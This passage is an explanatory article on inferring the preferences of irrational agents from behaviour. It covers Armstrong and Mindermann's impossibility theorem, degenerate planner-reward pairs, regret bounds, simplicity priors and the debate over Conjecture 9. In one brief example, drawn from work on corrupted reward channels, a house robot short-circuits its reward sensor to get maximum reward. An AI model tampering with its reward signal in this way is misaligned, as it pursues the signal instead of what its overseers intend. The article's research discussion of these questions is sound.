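# Structural and normative assumptions in inferring the preferences of irrational agents

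## What it takes to tell an agent's preferences from its errors

Preference inference is the attempt to work out what an agent wants by watching what it does. For example, a shopper choosing between a milk chocolate bar labeled "sweet" and a dark chocolate bar labeled "sour" buys the milk bar. She may prefer milk chocolate, or the labels may have put her off a dark bar she would have enjoyed more. An observer who sees only the purchase can't tell whether it reflects her taste or a mistake.

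Suppose a shopper buys a milk chocolate bar labelled "sweet" instead of a dark one, but buys the dark one when both bars are in plain wrappers. Her first purchase may have been a mistake caused by the label, or she may prefer milk chocolate to dark only when it is labelled "sweet", in which case she got what she wanted both times. Most people would find the second explanation silly, and they may well be right, but they would be relying on what they believed about people and chocolate before they watched her buy any.

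This difficulty matters in practice for AI research. Engineers often write an AI system's goal by hand, and the system sometimes behaves in ways nobody wanted because the written goal only roughly matches their real one. One remedy is to have the system infer the goal from human behaviour, but that behaviour is full of errors. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, both then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proved that an agent's wants cannot be separated from its errors using its behaviour alone. They also argued that favouring simple explanations does not solve the problem, so the missing information has to come from assumptions.

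### Policy, reward and planner

The notation comes from a draft of the same paper dated January 2018, *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy*. A *policy*, written π, is the full map from situations to the agent's actions, including situations that nobody ever observes. The shopper's policy covers two situations: with printed wrappers she takes milk, with plain wrappers she takes dark. A *reward function*, written R, is a numerical statement of what the agent wants. It gives every action in every situation a number (between −1 and 1 in the paper) and serves as the formal stand-in for preferences. Between reward and policy sits the *planner*, p, a function that takes in a reward function and returns a policy. The planner carries all of the agent's rationality and all of its biases. A perfect planner returns the policy that earns the most reward; a human being's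 planner presumably returns something worse. One equation ties the three together:

p(R) = π

Any planner and reward function that satisfy this equation for the observed policy form a *decomposition* of that policy, also called a *compatible pair*. Both interpretations of the shopper's behavior are decompositions.

| Reading | Reward function | Planner | Resulting policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misled shopper | 1 for dark, 0 for milk, whatever the wrapper | Takes a bar marked "sweet" if there is one, otherwise the bar with the higher reward | Milk if printed, dark if plain |
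| Label-lover | Printed wrappers: 1 for milk, 0 for dark. Plain wrappers: 1 for dark, 0 for milk | Always takes the bar with the higher reward | Milk if printed, dark if plain |

The last column is the same in both rows, so watching her shop for another year would not help. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer knows the entire policy from the start, so the ambiguity does not come from a lack of data.

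The *intended pair* is the decomposition that people would judge a reasonable account of the agent's wants and errors. Here, most people would presumably choose the misled shopper. The label-lover is a small example of a *degenerate pair*, which fits the policy perfectly but attributes all of the behavior to the reward or all of it to the planner. Degenerate pairs can be constructed for any agent. One assigns a reward of 1 to whatever the agent does and 0 to everything else, and treats the agent as perfectly rational. This implies that a cook who burns dinner wanted to burn it. Another sets every reward to zero and uses a planner that ignores the reward and returns the observed policy. This implies that the cook wants nothing and acts by rote.

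The formal setting is a Markov decision process without its reward function. It has a finite list of states, a finite list of actions, a starting state, and the probability that a given action in a given state leads to each next state. The agent must take the same action whenever it returns to the same state, which excludes agents that learn. The authors call this restriction severe but say that their results hold without it. If the planner is noisy, a pair of planner and reward function fits to the degree that it makes the observed behaviour probable.

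### Reading rewards off behaviour

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for a policy that earns high reward. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers the reward function from behaviour. If a commuter pays a £3 toll to save ten minutes, we can infer that ten minutes are worth at least £3 to her. A machine could instead copy what she does, but then it couldn't do better than she does, and the copied behaviour may be useless on a different road network, where her reward function might still apply. The reward function is also usually a much shorter description of the task.

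The inference from the toll assumes that she knew what she was doing. If she wrongly believed that the free road was flooded, the £3 she paid is weak evidence of how much she values her time. Researchers usually justify the inference by assuming that people act optimally, or optimally apart from random slips.

Economists use a similar idea called *revealed preference*, the principle that a person's choices show how she ranks her options. By this principle, someone who takes tea whenever coffee costs the same prefers tea. Even this inference requires a judgement about which choices count as the same choice. Armstrong's blog post *Normative assumptions: answers, emotions, and narratives* (2017) gives the example of a man who prefers cereal to curry on most mornings and curry to cereal at lunch. Nobody calls him inconsistent, because people accept that the time of day affects appetite, but they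 would if he switched for a reason they thought irrelevant. The post concludes that rationality is mainly a theory about what shouldn't matter to a choice.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) disputes three assumptions that AI researchers tend to adopt along with this tradition: that people approximately maximise expected utility (the average value of the outcomes, weighted by their probability), that a utility or reward function can represent their preferences, and that preferences adequately represent their values. The planner p relaxes only the first, since it can be as irrational as one likes. The equation p(R) = π still assumes that there is a reward function R worth inferring.

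An observer normally wants the reward function in order to act on it, and *regret* measures how badly that can go. Write V(π, R) for the total reward, as R counts it, that policy π can expect to collect. Then

Reg(π, R) = max V(π′, R) − V(π, R)

where the maximum runs over all available policies π′. Suppose a shopping program takes the shopper for a label-lover and orders her ten printed milk bars. If she was really the misled shopper, ten dark bars would have earned 10 and the milk bars earn 0, so the regret is 10. Nobody has to feel sorry about anything for regret in this sense to be large.

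A reward function is *identifiable* when the data and the stated assumptions together fix it uniquely, or up to harmless differences. Halving all the shopper's rewards, or adding the same small constant to each, leaves her best policy unchanged, so that ambiguity is harmless. A more serious ambiguity arises if the shop has no white chocolate, because her choices there don't reveal whether she likes it, but the shop can order some. Armstrong and Mindermann credit Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh with sorting the known ambiguities of inverse reinforcement learning into those that come from how the reward is written down and those that come from watching the agent in too few settings. Armstrong and Mindermann add a third kind, shown in the table, which comes from the agent's irrationality and would remain even if the shop stocked new products.

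Choosing the simpler explanation is one way to try to break the tie, but that explanation may not be sensible. Simplicity can be measured by *description length*, also called Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs an object. A million digits that alternate between 0 and 1 have a very short program, while a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has none much shorter than the record itself. Planners and reward functions also have description lengths, and the exact figure depends on the programming language.

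A later post, *Toy model of preference, bias, and extra information* (Armstrong, 2021), suggests why. Its example also involves someone buying chocolate, this time in an auction whose rules give bidders a reason to bid what the bar is worth to them. The post illustrates an argument that a person's preferences and biases carry more information than their behaviour does. An observer who sees the shopper's two purchases needs information from elsewhere to conclude that one of them was a mistake.

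### Two kinds of assumption

A *normative assumption* is an assumption about which values are likely or which behaviour is biased. Formally, it is whatever lets an observer favour one pair (p, R) over another pair (p′, R′) when both produce the same policy. Both pairs predict the same observations, so the observer cannot choose between them by observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's point that one cannot derive an "ought" from an "is" without a further premise, which helps to explain the word "normative".

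An observer who starts at even odds between the misled shopper and the label-lover is still at even odds after a hundred purchases, because each purchase is equally likely under both explanations. A normative assumption changes the odds, say to twenty to one. It can be part of the observer's prior or an extra adjustment made when the observer sees certain behaviour. Armstrong's *Normative assumptions: regret* (2017) treats these as equivalent in principle, though one may be feasible to compute when the other is not.

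Anchoring is the tendency to offer more for a product after hearing an irrelevant high number, and less after hearing an irrelevant low one. Calling it a bias is a normative assumption, because it depends on the claim that people don't value paying prices close to random numbers. This hardly feels like an assumption, and Armstrong remarks in *Normative assumptions: answers, emotions, and narratives* that he has yet to hear anyone argue the opposite. But a reader's comment under the post points out that someone who greatly enjoyed being anchored might pay extra for it, as people do for other pleasures. The prices that person paid would look just like the result of a bias, so prices alone can't show whether anchoring is an error or a preference.

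An observer can hear people say that anchoring is a bias, but speech is also behaviour. Treating it as an honest and competent report of the speaker's own errors is another normative assumption, though probably a good one.

Since no observation can establish these assumptions, Armstrong argues in *Normative assumptions: regret* that they are "part of the definition of the human reward function" rather than a means of finding one that already exists. A commenter objected that this seems to assume moral anti-realism, roughly the view that there are no moral facts independent of what people think, and that a realist could tell the same story in other terms. The objection seems right as far as it goes, because the mathematics only requires that the observer favour one pair over another, whether by discovering something or by deciding it.

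A *structural assumption* concerns which parts an agent has, how they connect, and which of them hold beliefs or preferences. An example is "this part stores beliefs and feeds that part, which selects actions". To use such an assumption, an observer needs some access to the mechanism behind the policy. Suppose someone could trace the word "sweet" through the shopper's brain. If the word changes her stored beliefs about how the bar will taste, and the bar then tastes different from what she expected, she made a mistake. If it bypasses her beliefs and acts on the part that holds her preferences, it becomes more plausible that she likes the label itself. Both accounts fit all her purchases, but they differ in how the word affects her brain. Tracing would show only how the neurons connect, so the observer would still have to assume that a particular group of them holds beliefs.

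### How the terms arose

Armstrong was writing about "normative assumptions" in blog posts by early November 2017, and the January 2018 draft has a section under that heading. In the abstract of the version that appeared at NeurIPS 2018, a machine learning conference, Armstrong and Mindermann write that the problem calls for simple "normative" assumptions "which cannot be deduced exclusively from observations". They also consider internal structure in one appendix, where they examine a poker player's algorithm to find out what she wants. This works on the condition that the variables mean what their names suggest, but the paper has no separate name for that sort of condition.

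Armstrong introduced the term "structural assumptions" in his August 2020 post *Learning human preferences*, which separates knowledge of an agent's behaviour from knowledge of its algorithm and of what the algorithm's parts mean. The paper's normative assumptions concerned the agent's values or biases. In the post's more general setting, he calls them "structural" because they can also concern beliefs or other features of the agent's internal structure. In this usage, structural assumptions include normative ones. For example, Armstrong suggests assuming that preferences change much more slowly than beliefs, but also assuming "this behaviour shows a bias", which would have been a typical normative assumption three years earlier.

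Below, "normative" is used more narrowly, for assumptions about values and biases, and "structural" for assumptions about parts, connections and roles. The assumption that preferences change slowly counts as structural, since it helps to identify which part is which. This narrower usage makes it easier to ask what each kind of assumption contributes, but it can wrongly suggest that the two are rivals. Armstrong added structural assumptions in 2020 and kept the normative ones. Structural assumptions are also not a more objective substitute, because an observer who labels one part of the shopper's brain "preferences" has decided what counts as her wants, which is the kind of decision normative assumptions were needed for.

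## What behaviour and simplicity can settle

An observer who knows that an agent is perfectly rational can learn almost everything about what it wants by watching it in enough different settings. Without that knowledge, the same observations don't rule out any reward function. More data affects each of the three ambiguities of inverse reinforcement learning differently.

### Rescaling, too few environments and unknown rationality

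An *environment* here is a decision process without its reward function. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) proved that rescaling rewards, or shifting them all by the same amount, does not change an agent's behaviour in any environment. For example, an agent that values four places at 1, 2, 3 and 4 would behave the same if it valued them at 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1.

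Amin and Singh put indifferent agents in the same category. An agent that values every place equally has no reason to avoid any policy, so indifference is consistent with any behaviour, however many environments the observer tries. They therefore require an inference method to succeed only for agents that have preferences. That is sensible for mice and shoppers, but it already assumes something about the agent that its behaviour can't confirm.

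A more important ambiguity arises when we watch an agent in too few environments. Amin and Singh describe an agent in a maze that always takes the shortest path to a square x. It may care only about x, or it may also get a smaller reward from a square y that lies on some of those paths. The agent would walk the same way through this maze in either case, but we can tell the two apart by moving the walls. If the agent goes to y when y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11 steps away, it must value y, and we can use the distances to estimate roughly how much.

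An experimenter who could rearrange the environment at will would need few experiments to infer a rational agent's reward function. She would first pair up the places and let the agent choose, at each place, between staying there and moving to its partner. The agent chooses the better place, so each round halves the candidates for its favourite, and ten rounds are enough for 1,024 places. The same procedure finds the place it likes least. At every other place, she would then offer a choice between staying and a gamble that leads to the worst place with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. She raises α if the agent gambles and lowers it if the agent stays, and each answer halves the range in which the value of that place can lie. By Amin and Singh's Theorem 4, this procedure recovers the reward function to any desired accuracy, up to rescaling.

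Few experimenters have that much control. In Amin and Singh's simulations, the experimenter could only add and remove walls in a 10 × 10 grid, where one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. They applied a standard inference method to many mazes separately, and even the best result misjudged the value of at least one square by more than 5.

More data from the same environment would not have helped. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out a theorem on what remains open when the observer knows the planner and has unlimited data from one environment. Attach any number Φ(s) to each state s, and add the following to the reward for taking an action in s:

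Φ(s) − β E[Φ(s′)]

Here s′ is the next state, E is the average over the states the action may lead to, and β is the factor by which the agent discounts later rewards. Whatever the agent does, these additions cancel out on average, except for the number attached to its starting state, so its behaviour stays the same. The cancellation depends on where the actions lead, so it can fail in a new environment, but it will hold in the old one however often we observe the agent there.

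These methods all need a known link between what the agent wants and what it does. When the agent stays at one place instead of moving to another, Amin and Singh's experimenter rules out every reward function that ranks the other place higher, because a rational agent with such a reward function would have moved. If the agent may be irrational, she can rule out only the pairing of such a reward function with a planner that would have moved. The reward function remains possible if the planner errs here. New environments don't remove this ambiguity, because an agent of unknown rationality may err in any of them.

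Partial knowledge of an agent's rationality may help very little in inferring its preferences. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers an agent that is still learning to act well. The observer knows only that the agent is a "no-regret" learner, which means roughly that its average shortfall from the best policy shrinks to zero over time. In general, the observer can find out which action the agent prefers in each state, but nothing about how it ranks the other actions.

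Most applied work assumes rationality. In their survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) report that the largest published application they know of fitted 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of suggested routes by 16 to 24 per cent. The assumption is evidently good enough to be useful for driving. But however many trips the data contain, a driver who sticks to a slow road out of habit can look just like one who enjoys it.

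### Every reward function fits every policy

Armstrong and Mindermann state the problem in its most general form as Theorem 1, which has two halves:

- For every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π.
- For every planner p and every policy π that p can produce, there is a reward function R such that p(R) = π.

To prove the first half, let p be the planner that returns π for every reward function, including R. For the second half, if p can produce π, then it does so for some reward function, and we can take that function as R. Armstrong and Mindermann call the proof trivial.

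The proof is short because the definition of a planner doesn't require it to be good at pursuing R. Excluding planners that ignore their input wouldn't help, because other planners would serve just as well. One example is a planner that is perfectly rational for every reward function except R, for which it returns π. Suppose R is a wish to eat as little chocolate as possible. On this account, the shopper who buys a bar on every visit has a peculiar weakness specific to that wish, and we can't rule this out from her purchases.

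The second half applies similarly to planners. A perfectly rational planner can produce any policy, since a reward for exactly what the agent does makes that behaviour optimal. So behaviour can show that an agent is irrational only if the observer already has some idea of what it might want. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) still starts from the premise that, without a correct assumption about how rewards lead to behaviour, many pairs of reward function and planner explain the same observations.

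Theorem 1 leaves every reward function possible, but some might still be more probable than others. To work out how probable each one is, the observer needs P(π | R), the chance that an agent with reward function R follows policy π. Armstrong and Mindermann write this as a sum over planners,

P(π | R) = Σₚ P(π | R, p) P(p)

and point out that it is undefined until someone supplies P(p), the prior probability of each planner. An observer who wants to assume nothing might treat all planners as equally likely. The following count, which is not in their paper, shows what she would then learn.

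The shopper faces two situations and has two actions in each, so there are four possible policies. Suppose the observer is considering N reward functions. A planner assigns one of the four policies to each of them, so there are 4ᴺ planners. Now pick any reward function and keep only the planners that send it to the observed policy. The other N − 1 reward functions can still go anywhere, which leaves 4ᴺ⁻¹ planners, or a quarter of the total. With three reward functions, for example, 16 of the 64 planners remain. The fraction is a quarter whichever reward function we pick, so Bayes' rule gives

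P(R | π) = P(R) × ¼ ÷ ¼ = P(R)

An observer who initially thought there was a 70% chance that the shopper preferred dark chocolate still thinks so after learning her entire policy. Adding more situations makes the fraction smaller, but it is still equal for all reward functions, so the observer still learns nothing about her preferences.

To learn something, she has to favour some planners over others. Suppose she assigns probability 0.7 to the policy that is best for the shopper's reward function, and 0.1 to each of the other three. The observed policy is best for the label-lover but not for the misled shopper, who would do better to buy dark chocolate every time, so the purchases favour the label-lover by seven to one. Assuming that people are mostly rational makes behaviour informative, but here it favours the explanation most people would call silly.

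### The cost of acting on the wrong reward function

This ambiguity would matter less if a cautious program could do reasonably well whatever the agent wanted. Armstrong and Mindermann take a theorem that limits how well caution can work from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017). Everitt and colleagues study agents that receive a possibly corrupted version of their true reward. In one example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then gives the maximum reading. Armstrong and Mindermann treat irrational behaviour as a similar corruption, because the observer sees a distorted version of the policy that would best serve the agent's reward function.

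Whatever policy π the program follows,

max Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ max Reg(π′, R)

where the maximum on the left runs over all reward functions R, and the one on the right over all reward functions and all policies π′. For every policy, in other words, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half of the worst regret possible.

The proof pairs each reward function with its reverse. If rewards run from −1 to 1, the reverse of R is −R, and any policy that earns a total of V under R earns −V under −R. The proof uses the R with the widest gap between the highest total any policy can earn, M, and the lowest, m. This gap, M − m, is the largest regret any policy can have. If our program's policy earns V under R, its regret is M − V under R and V − m under −R. These regrets add up to M − m, so at least one of them is at least half of M − m.

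Suppose a shopping program must order ten bars, each worth 1 if the shopper likes that kind and −1 if she doesn't. If it orders ten dark bars, its regret is 0 if she likes dark and 20 if she likes milk. If it orders five of each, its regret is 10 either way. Splitting the order minimises the program's worst-case regret, but that regret is still half of the maximum. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) has a similar example with two states, only one of which is worth anything. A program that doesn't know which state is valuable can do no better than alternate between them, so it loses half of the attainable value.

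The bound applies to the worst case and holds only if every reward function remains possible. It does not estimate how much regret a program is likely to have in practice. Armstrong and Mindermann call the potential regret "near-maximal" in their introduction, but the theorem shows only that it can be at least half the maximum.

Everitt and colleagues find their result unsurprising, since a reward signal that may be corrupted in any way has effectively no connection with the true reward. To get positive results, they assume that some states are known to be safe and that at most a fixed number of the others are corrupt. For preference inference, the equivalent assumption would be that people choose well in certain situations and err in only a few of the rest. The shopper's purchases can't establish this, for the reasons given in Theorem 1.

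### Six explanations of the same bids

The planners in these proofs are artificial, so the proofs leave open whether the problem arises for realistic people. Armstrong's chocolate auction involves ordinary tastes and familiar biases. A shopper bids for a chocolate bar in a second-price auction, where the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Her bid affects whether she wins but not what she then pays, so she does best to bid exactly what the bar is worth to her. Before she bids, the auctioneer mentions an irrelevant high or low number. He then announces either a milk bar, which he calls "sweet", or a dark bar, which he calls "sour".

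In Armstrong's version, the preferred bar is worth €40 and the other €30, and each bias shifts the bid by €10. Biases of different sizes make the example easier to follow, so suppose instead that the preferred bar is worth 8 and the other 6. Anchoring raises a bid by 1 after a high number and lowers it by 1 after a low one. For some people, the word "sweet" also raises the bid by 2 and "sour" lowers it by 2, regardless of how the bar tastes.

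One shopper prefers milk chocolate, and the numbers she hears influence her. Another prefers dark chocolate, and both the numbers and the words influence her.

| Number heard | Bar announced | Milk lover's bid | Dark lover's bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Milk, "sweet" | 8 + 1 = 9 | 6 + 1 + 2 = 9 |
| Low | Milk, "sweet" | 8 − 1 = 7 | 6 − 1 + 2 = 7 |
| High | Dark, "sour" | 6 + 1 = 7 | 8 + 1 − 2 = 7 |
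| Low | Dark, "sour" | 6 − 1 = 5 | 8 − 1 − 2 = 5 |

The words make the shopper who prefers dark chocolate bid as if she preferred milk chocolate just as strongly. The two shoppers therefore bid the same in every case, but a program that bought each of them the bar she bid more for would please only the one who prefers milk.

An observer can also reinterpret each bias as something the person enjoys. Someone may enjoy being anchored and be willing to give up 1 for it. Someone may actually enjoy a bar more when it is called "sweet", much as a placebo can work to some extent on a patient who knows what it is. With these possibilities included, Armstrong lists six explanations of the bids.

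| Preferred chocolate | Other pleasures | Biases |
|---|---|---|
| Milk | None | Numbers |
| Milk | Naming a price near the number heard | None |
| Dark | None | Numbers and words |
| Dark | Naming a price near the number heard | Words |
| Dark | Eating a bar called "sweet" rather than "sour" | Numbers |
| Dark | Both of these | None |

If all six are equally likely, picking out the right one takes log₂ 6 (about 2.6) bits of information beyond what the bids contain.

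We could run another experiment, such as letting the shopper choose the number that the auctioneer mentions. Armstrong suggests that someone who enjoys naming prices near that number would choose 0, so that a low bid would give her that pleasure. Someone who knows that numbers bias her would choose the price she already meant to bid, and someone unaware of the bias might choose at random. If the shopper chooses the price she meant to bid, we can explain her behaviour without a bias only by assuming that she has another pleasure, such as naming her true valuation when asked to pick a number. This seems contrived, and most people would conclude that she has a bias.

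Armstrong replies that it seems contrived only because of what we already believe about people. We assume that they want money, that one euro is as good to them as another, and that they are fairly efficient at getting more of it. We also assume that they either recognise the bias and try to remove it or think the number irrelevant. We also rely on such beliefs if we try to detect the influence of the words by calling the dark bar "full-bodied" instead of "sour". That experiment is informative only if we know that "full-bodied" has more pleasant associations for people, which a program would not automatically know.

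These assumptions may well be true, and Armstrong thinks they are. He objects only to the idea that the experiment can reveal the shopper's preferences without them. The experiment is useful because it rules out some of the six explanations as they stand. But choosing a number is just one more situation in the shopper's policy, and Theorem 1 already covers them all. Each excluded explanation has a slightly longer replacement that also fits the new result, so the observer needs some reason to prefer the shorter one.

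### Three degenerate pairs

Under a *No Free Lunch* theorem, no method of inference or search does better than others when every possibility is allowed. Researchers usually escape such theorems by favouring simple possibilities. For example, any number could follow 2, 4, 6, 8, but someone who prefers short rules will expect 10. Perhaps an observer could likewise choose the compatible pair with the shortest description.

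A planner and reward function that together produce a policy can't be much shorter than the policy itself, because a program that outputs the pair needs only a few more instructions to apply the planner to the reward function and output the policy. Any such pair that we can build from the policy with only a little extra code is therefore close to the shortest possible. Armstrong and Mindermann build three, and the shopper's world of two situations and two actions is large enough to show all of them.

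| Pair | Printed: milk | Printed: dark | Plain: milk | Plain: dark | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Ignores the rewards and returns the observed policy |
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| Anti-greedy | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |

The four middle columns give the reward for each purchase. All three pairs produce the observed purchases. The indifferent and greedy pairs are the two that explained the burnt dinner earlier, and for this shopper the greedy pair corresponds to the label-lover. The anti-greedy pair describes someone who always does what she dislikes.

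None of these pairs gives a real account of the shopper's mistakes. Under the indifferent and greedy pairs she makes none, so her regret is always zero. Under the anti-greedy pair her regret is 1 at every step, because she earns −1 when she could have earned 0. (Armstrong and Mindermann give this regret as −1 in a footnote, but by their definition it should be positive.) The misled shopper, by contrast, makes a mistake in one situation and not in the other, and people would want an account of her preferences to capture this.

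### Reasonable languages

Description length depends on the programming language, so someone could design a language that makes any pair of planner and reward function they choose the simplest. For example, a language could represent the misled shopper's pair with the single character "0" and require millions of characters for every other pair. The lengths of the shortest descriptions in two languages differ by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates one language into the other, but that amount can be arbitrarily large. Which languages count as reasonable is an old and unsolved question.

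Armstrong and Mindermann settle for a definition that suits their purpose. They consider four ways of converting one pair into another:

- run the planner on the reward function to get the policy, then build the indifferent pair from it
- run the planner in the same way, then build the greedy pair
- build the greedy pair, then reverse the signs of both its parts, which gives the anti-greedy pair
- reverse the signs of the original planner and reward function.

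Reversing the sign of a planner p means replacing it with the planner −p, which reverses every reward it receives and then acts as p would. K(p, R) is the description length of the pair (p, R). A language is *c-reasonable* if none of the four conversions ever increases K by more than c. It is reasonable if it is c-reasonable for some intuitively small c.

This definition assumes much of what the proofs need, so the argument depends on whether ordinary programming languages satisfy it. They plausibly do. The conversions use only a few basic operations, such as running a function, changing a sign or attaching a list of zeros, and the greedy planner needs little more than a loop that finds the best action. A programmer could write each of these in a few lines, and the code would be no longer for a human's policy than for the shopper's.

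### Propositions 7 and 8

By Proposition 7, in a c-reasonable language, the description of each degenerate pair is at most c longer than that of the shortest compatible pair. The proof converts the shortest compatible pair, whatever it is, into each degenerate pair, which adds at most c to the description length. Suppose the shortest compatible pair takes a million bits to describe and c is 200 bits. The shortest description of the indifferent pair is then between 1,000,000 and 1,000,200 bits long. The same reasoning applies to the greedy and anti-greedy pairs.

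An observer who favours simplicity will therefore rank the degenerate pairs near the top, but the proposition doesn't guarantee that one of them comes first. Even a gap that seems small may greatly affect probability. A common simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for every extra bit, so a gap of 200 bits would multiply the odds in favour of the simpler explanation by 2²⁰⁰. Under such a prior, "comparable complexity" means comparable probability only if c is very small.

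Proposition 7 does not show that the intended pair is any less simple than the others. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that its description is substantially longer than those of the simplest pairs (Conjecture 9), and they support this with arguments but do not prove it. Later statements sometimes blur this distinction. In the comments on the blog post *Preferences and biases, the information argument*, a reader objects that human behaviour already contains a lot of information. The reply is that full rationality explains all of it and is "strictly simpler" than any explanation that includes biases. Proposition 7 shows only that full rationality is about as simple as the best alternative.

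Proposition 8 doesn't depend on the conjecture. For any compatible pair (p, R), the pair (−p, −R) is also compatible, and in a c-reasonable language the two description lengths differ by at most c. Compatibility follows from the definition of −p, because the two changes of sign cancel:

−p(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π

The lengths are close because reversing the signs adds at most c to a description, and reversing them again restores the original pair.

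Reversing the misled shopper in this way gives a person who prefers milk chocolate, takes a bar marked "sweet" if there is one, and otherwise takes the bar she likes less. She makes the same purchases as the misled shopper. A program for her would need an instruction to find the lowest reward instead of the highest, which takes no more code to write.

Proposition 8 is therefore a problem even for an observer who has found the intended pair. The reversed pair is about as simple and fits the behaviour just as well, but it implies that the agent wants the exact opposite. The proof of the regret bound used the same pairing of R with −R, but that bound assumed total ignorance. Adding a preference for simple explanations does not reliably exclude the wrong pair. The two may differ slightly in length, but the argument gives no reason to expect the right one to be shorter.

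### Running time and other measures

A measure of simplicity can count running time as well as description length, and one that penalised slow programs might exclude the greedy pair. The pair is short to describe but inefficient to run. To score an action, its reward function computes what the agent would do and checks whether this is the same action. The greedy planner repeats this for every available action, so an agent with 1,000 possible actions would have to compute its own behaviour 1,000 times before acting.

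Armstrong and Mindermann consider two such measures. Both add the length of a program for the planner to the length of one for the reward function. One then adds the time taken to run them together, while the other adds only the logarithm of that time. With a base-2 logarithm, repeating a calculation 1,000 times adds only about 10 to the total. Adding the full running time would penalise the greedy pair much more heavily than adding its logarithm.

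Proposition 10 extends Proposition 7 to both measures. The indifferent pair needs no change, because its planner ignores the rewards and takes about as long to run as the policy. The other two pairs need modified planners, which work only if they receive the reward function's code and can read it. The code for the greedy pair's reward function has a recognisable form, in which it runs the policy and compares the result with a given action. If the code has this form, the modified greedy planner extracts the policy, runs it once and takes the action it prescribes. Otherwise, it behaves like the ordinary greedy planner. Its output is the same as before in every case, but it is now almost as fast as the policy.

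Armstrong and Mindermann only sketch this proof. A planner that inspects code in this way is also an odd model of a person, so someone could reasonably exclude it. But the indifferent pair is enough to cause the problem without the trick or the extra assumption.

Other suggestions limit the complexity of only one part of the pair. Limiting the reward function doesn't help because the indifferent pair has the simplest reward function possible, and limiting the planner doesn't help because the greedy planner is very simple. A more promising idea is to require the planner and the reward function to have similar complexity, which excludes all three degenerate pairs.

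Armstrong and Mindermann answer this by dividing the situations into two groups with a simple rule, then using the indifferent pair in one group and the greedy pair in the other. When the wrappers are printed, the shopper might buy milk chocolate by rote, but when they are plain, she might buy dark because she wants it. Changing the rule can divide the complexity between planner and reward function in almost any proportion. The resulting mixture may not be the simplest pair that meets the requirement, but they see no reason to think the intended pair would be simpler.

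## Whether simplicity could still pick out the right answer

If an observer ranks all compatible pairs from shortest to longest description, the three degenerate pairs will be near the top, but this doesn't determine where the intended pair ranks. If the intended pair's description were even slightly shorter than every other pair's, an observer who always chose the shortest description would learn what the agent wants.

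Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that, in a reasonable language, a sensible account of a person's wants and errors is much more complex than the simplest pair that fits the person's behaviour (Conjecture 9).

They give three arguments for the conjecture. First, such an account needs a lot of detail because it has to specify which influences on a choice are biases and how strong each one is. Second, human judgements of rationality could easily have been different. People excuse the effect of the time of day on a choice, for example, but not the effect of a random number, and a short program would be unlikely to make the same distinctions. Third, nobody has found a simple method of separating wants from errors, although philosophers and economists have long looked for one.

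### The bias function

In an early draft, Armstrong and Mindermann tried to prove that the intended pair is longer than the degenerate ones. They used a *bias function*, B, which records how far the agent's action in each situation s falls short of the best available action:

B(s) = R(s, π(s)) − maxₐ R(s, a)

A value of 0 means the agent took the action with the highest immediate reward, and a negative value means it took one with a lower immediate reward. The values for the shopper's two purchases are as follows.

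| Pair | B with printed wrappers | B with plain wrappers |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 |
| Greedy (the label-lover) | 0 | 0 |
| Anti-greedy | −1 | −1 |
| Misled shopper | −1 | 0 |
| Misled shopper with both signs reversed | 0 | −1 |

Each degenerate pair has a bias function with the same value in every situation. The misled shopper's bias function varies with the situation, and a real person's would presumably vary in complicated ways. Some of that variation would not reflect bias. For example, someone who saves for retirement gives up immediate reward, so B counts every deposit as a shortfall even if she plans perfectly.

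The proof compares K(π), the description length of the policy alone, with K(π, B), the description length of the policy together with the intended pair's bias function B. Anyone who has the intended pair can quickly compute both the policy and B, so the pair can be at most C bits shorter than K(π, B), where C is a constant that covers small conversions of this kind. The three degenerate pairs are each at most 4C bits longer than K(π). If K(π, B) exceeds K(π) by more than 5C, the intended pair is therefore longer than all three degenerate pairs.

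Suppose C is 50 bits and the policy takes a million bits. The degenerate pairs then take at most 1,000,200 bits. If the policy and the bias function together take more than 1,000,250 bits, the intended pair takes more than 1,000,200 bits, which is more than any of the degenerate pairs.

This proof assumes that the bias function adds more than 5C bits to the policy, which is most of what it was meant to establish. A NeurIPS reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's submission called the assumption strong and unjustified, and thought they had chosen 5 to make the proof work. The reviewer also pointed out that C might be large, since it has to cover several conversions, and asked for upper bounds on it. Armstrong and Mindermann persuaded the reviewer that the assumption was plausible, but in the published paper they only conjecture that the intended pair is more complex.

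According to the draft, a simple way to get from the policy to the bias function would undermine the assumption. The later dispute is largely about whether such a way exists.

### The Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, replied that Conjecture 9 might be false. The *Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis*, as he calls it, is that the intended pair happens to be the simplest way to generate the policy.

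The results about the degenerate pairs leave open the possibility that the intended pair is simpler. A program that listed a person's action in every possible situation would be enormous. A much shorter one might represent what she likes and how she tends to go wrong, then compute her actions from that. If the shortest program for her policy works this way, it contains the intended planner and reward function. The indifferent pair must also contain a program for her policy, so its shortest version contains this same program, plus a few instructions that make its planner ignore the reward function it is given. The intended pair might take 1,000,000 bits and the indifferent pair 1,000,020.

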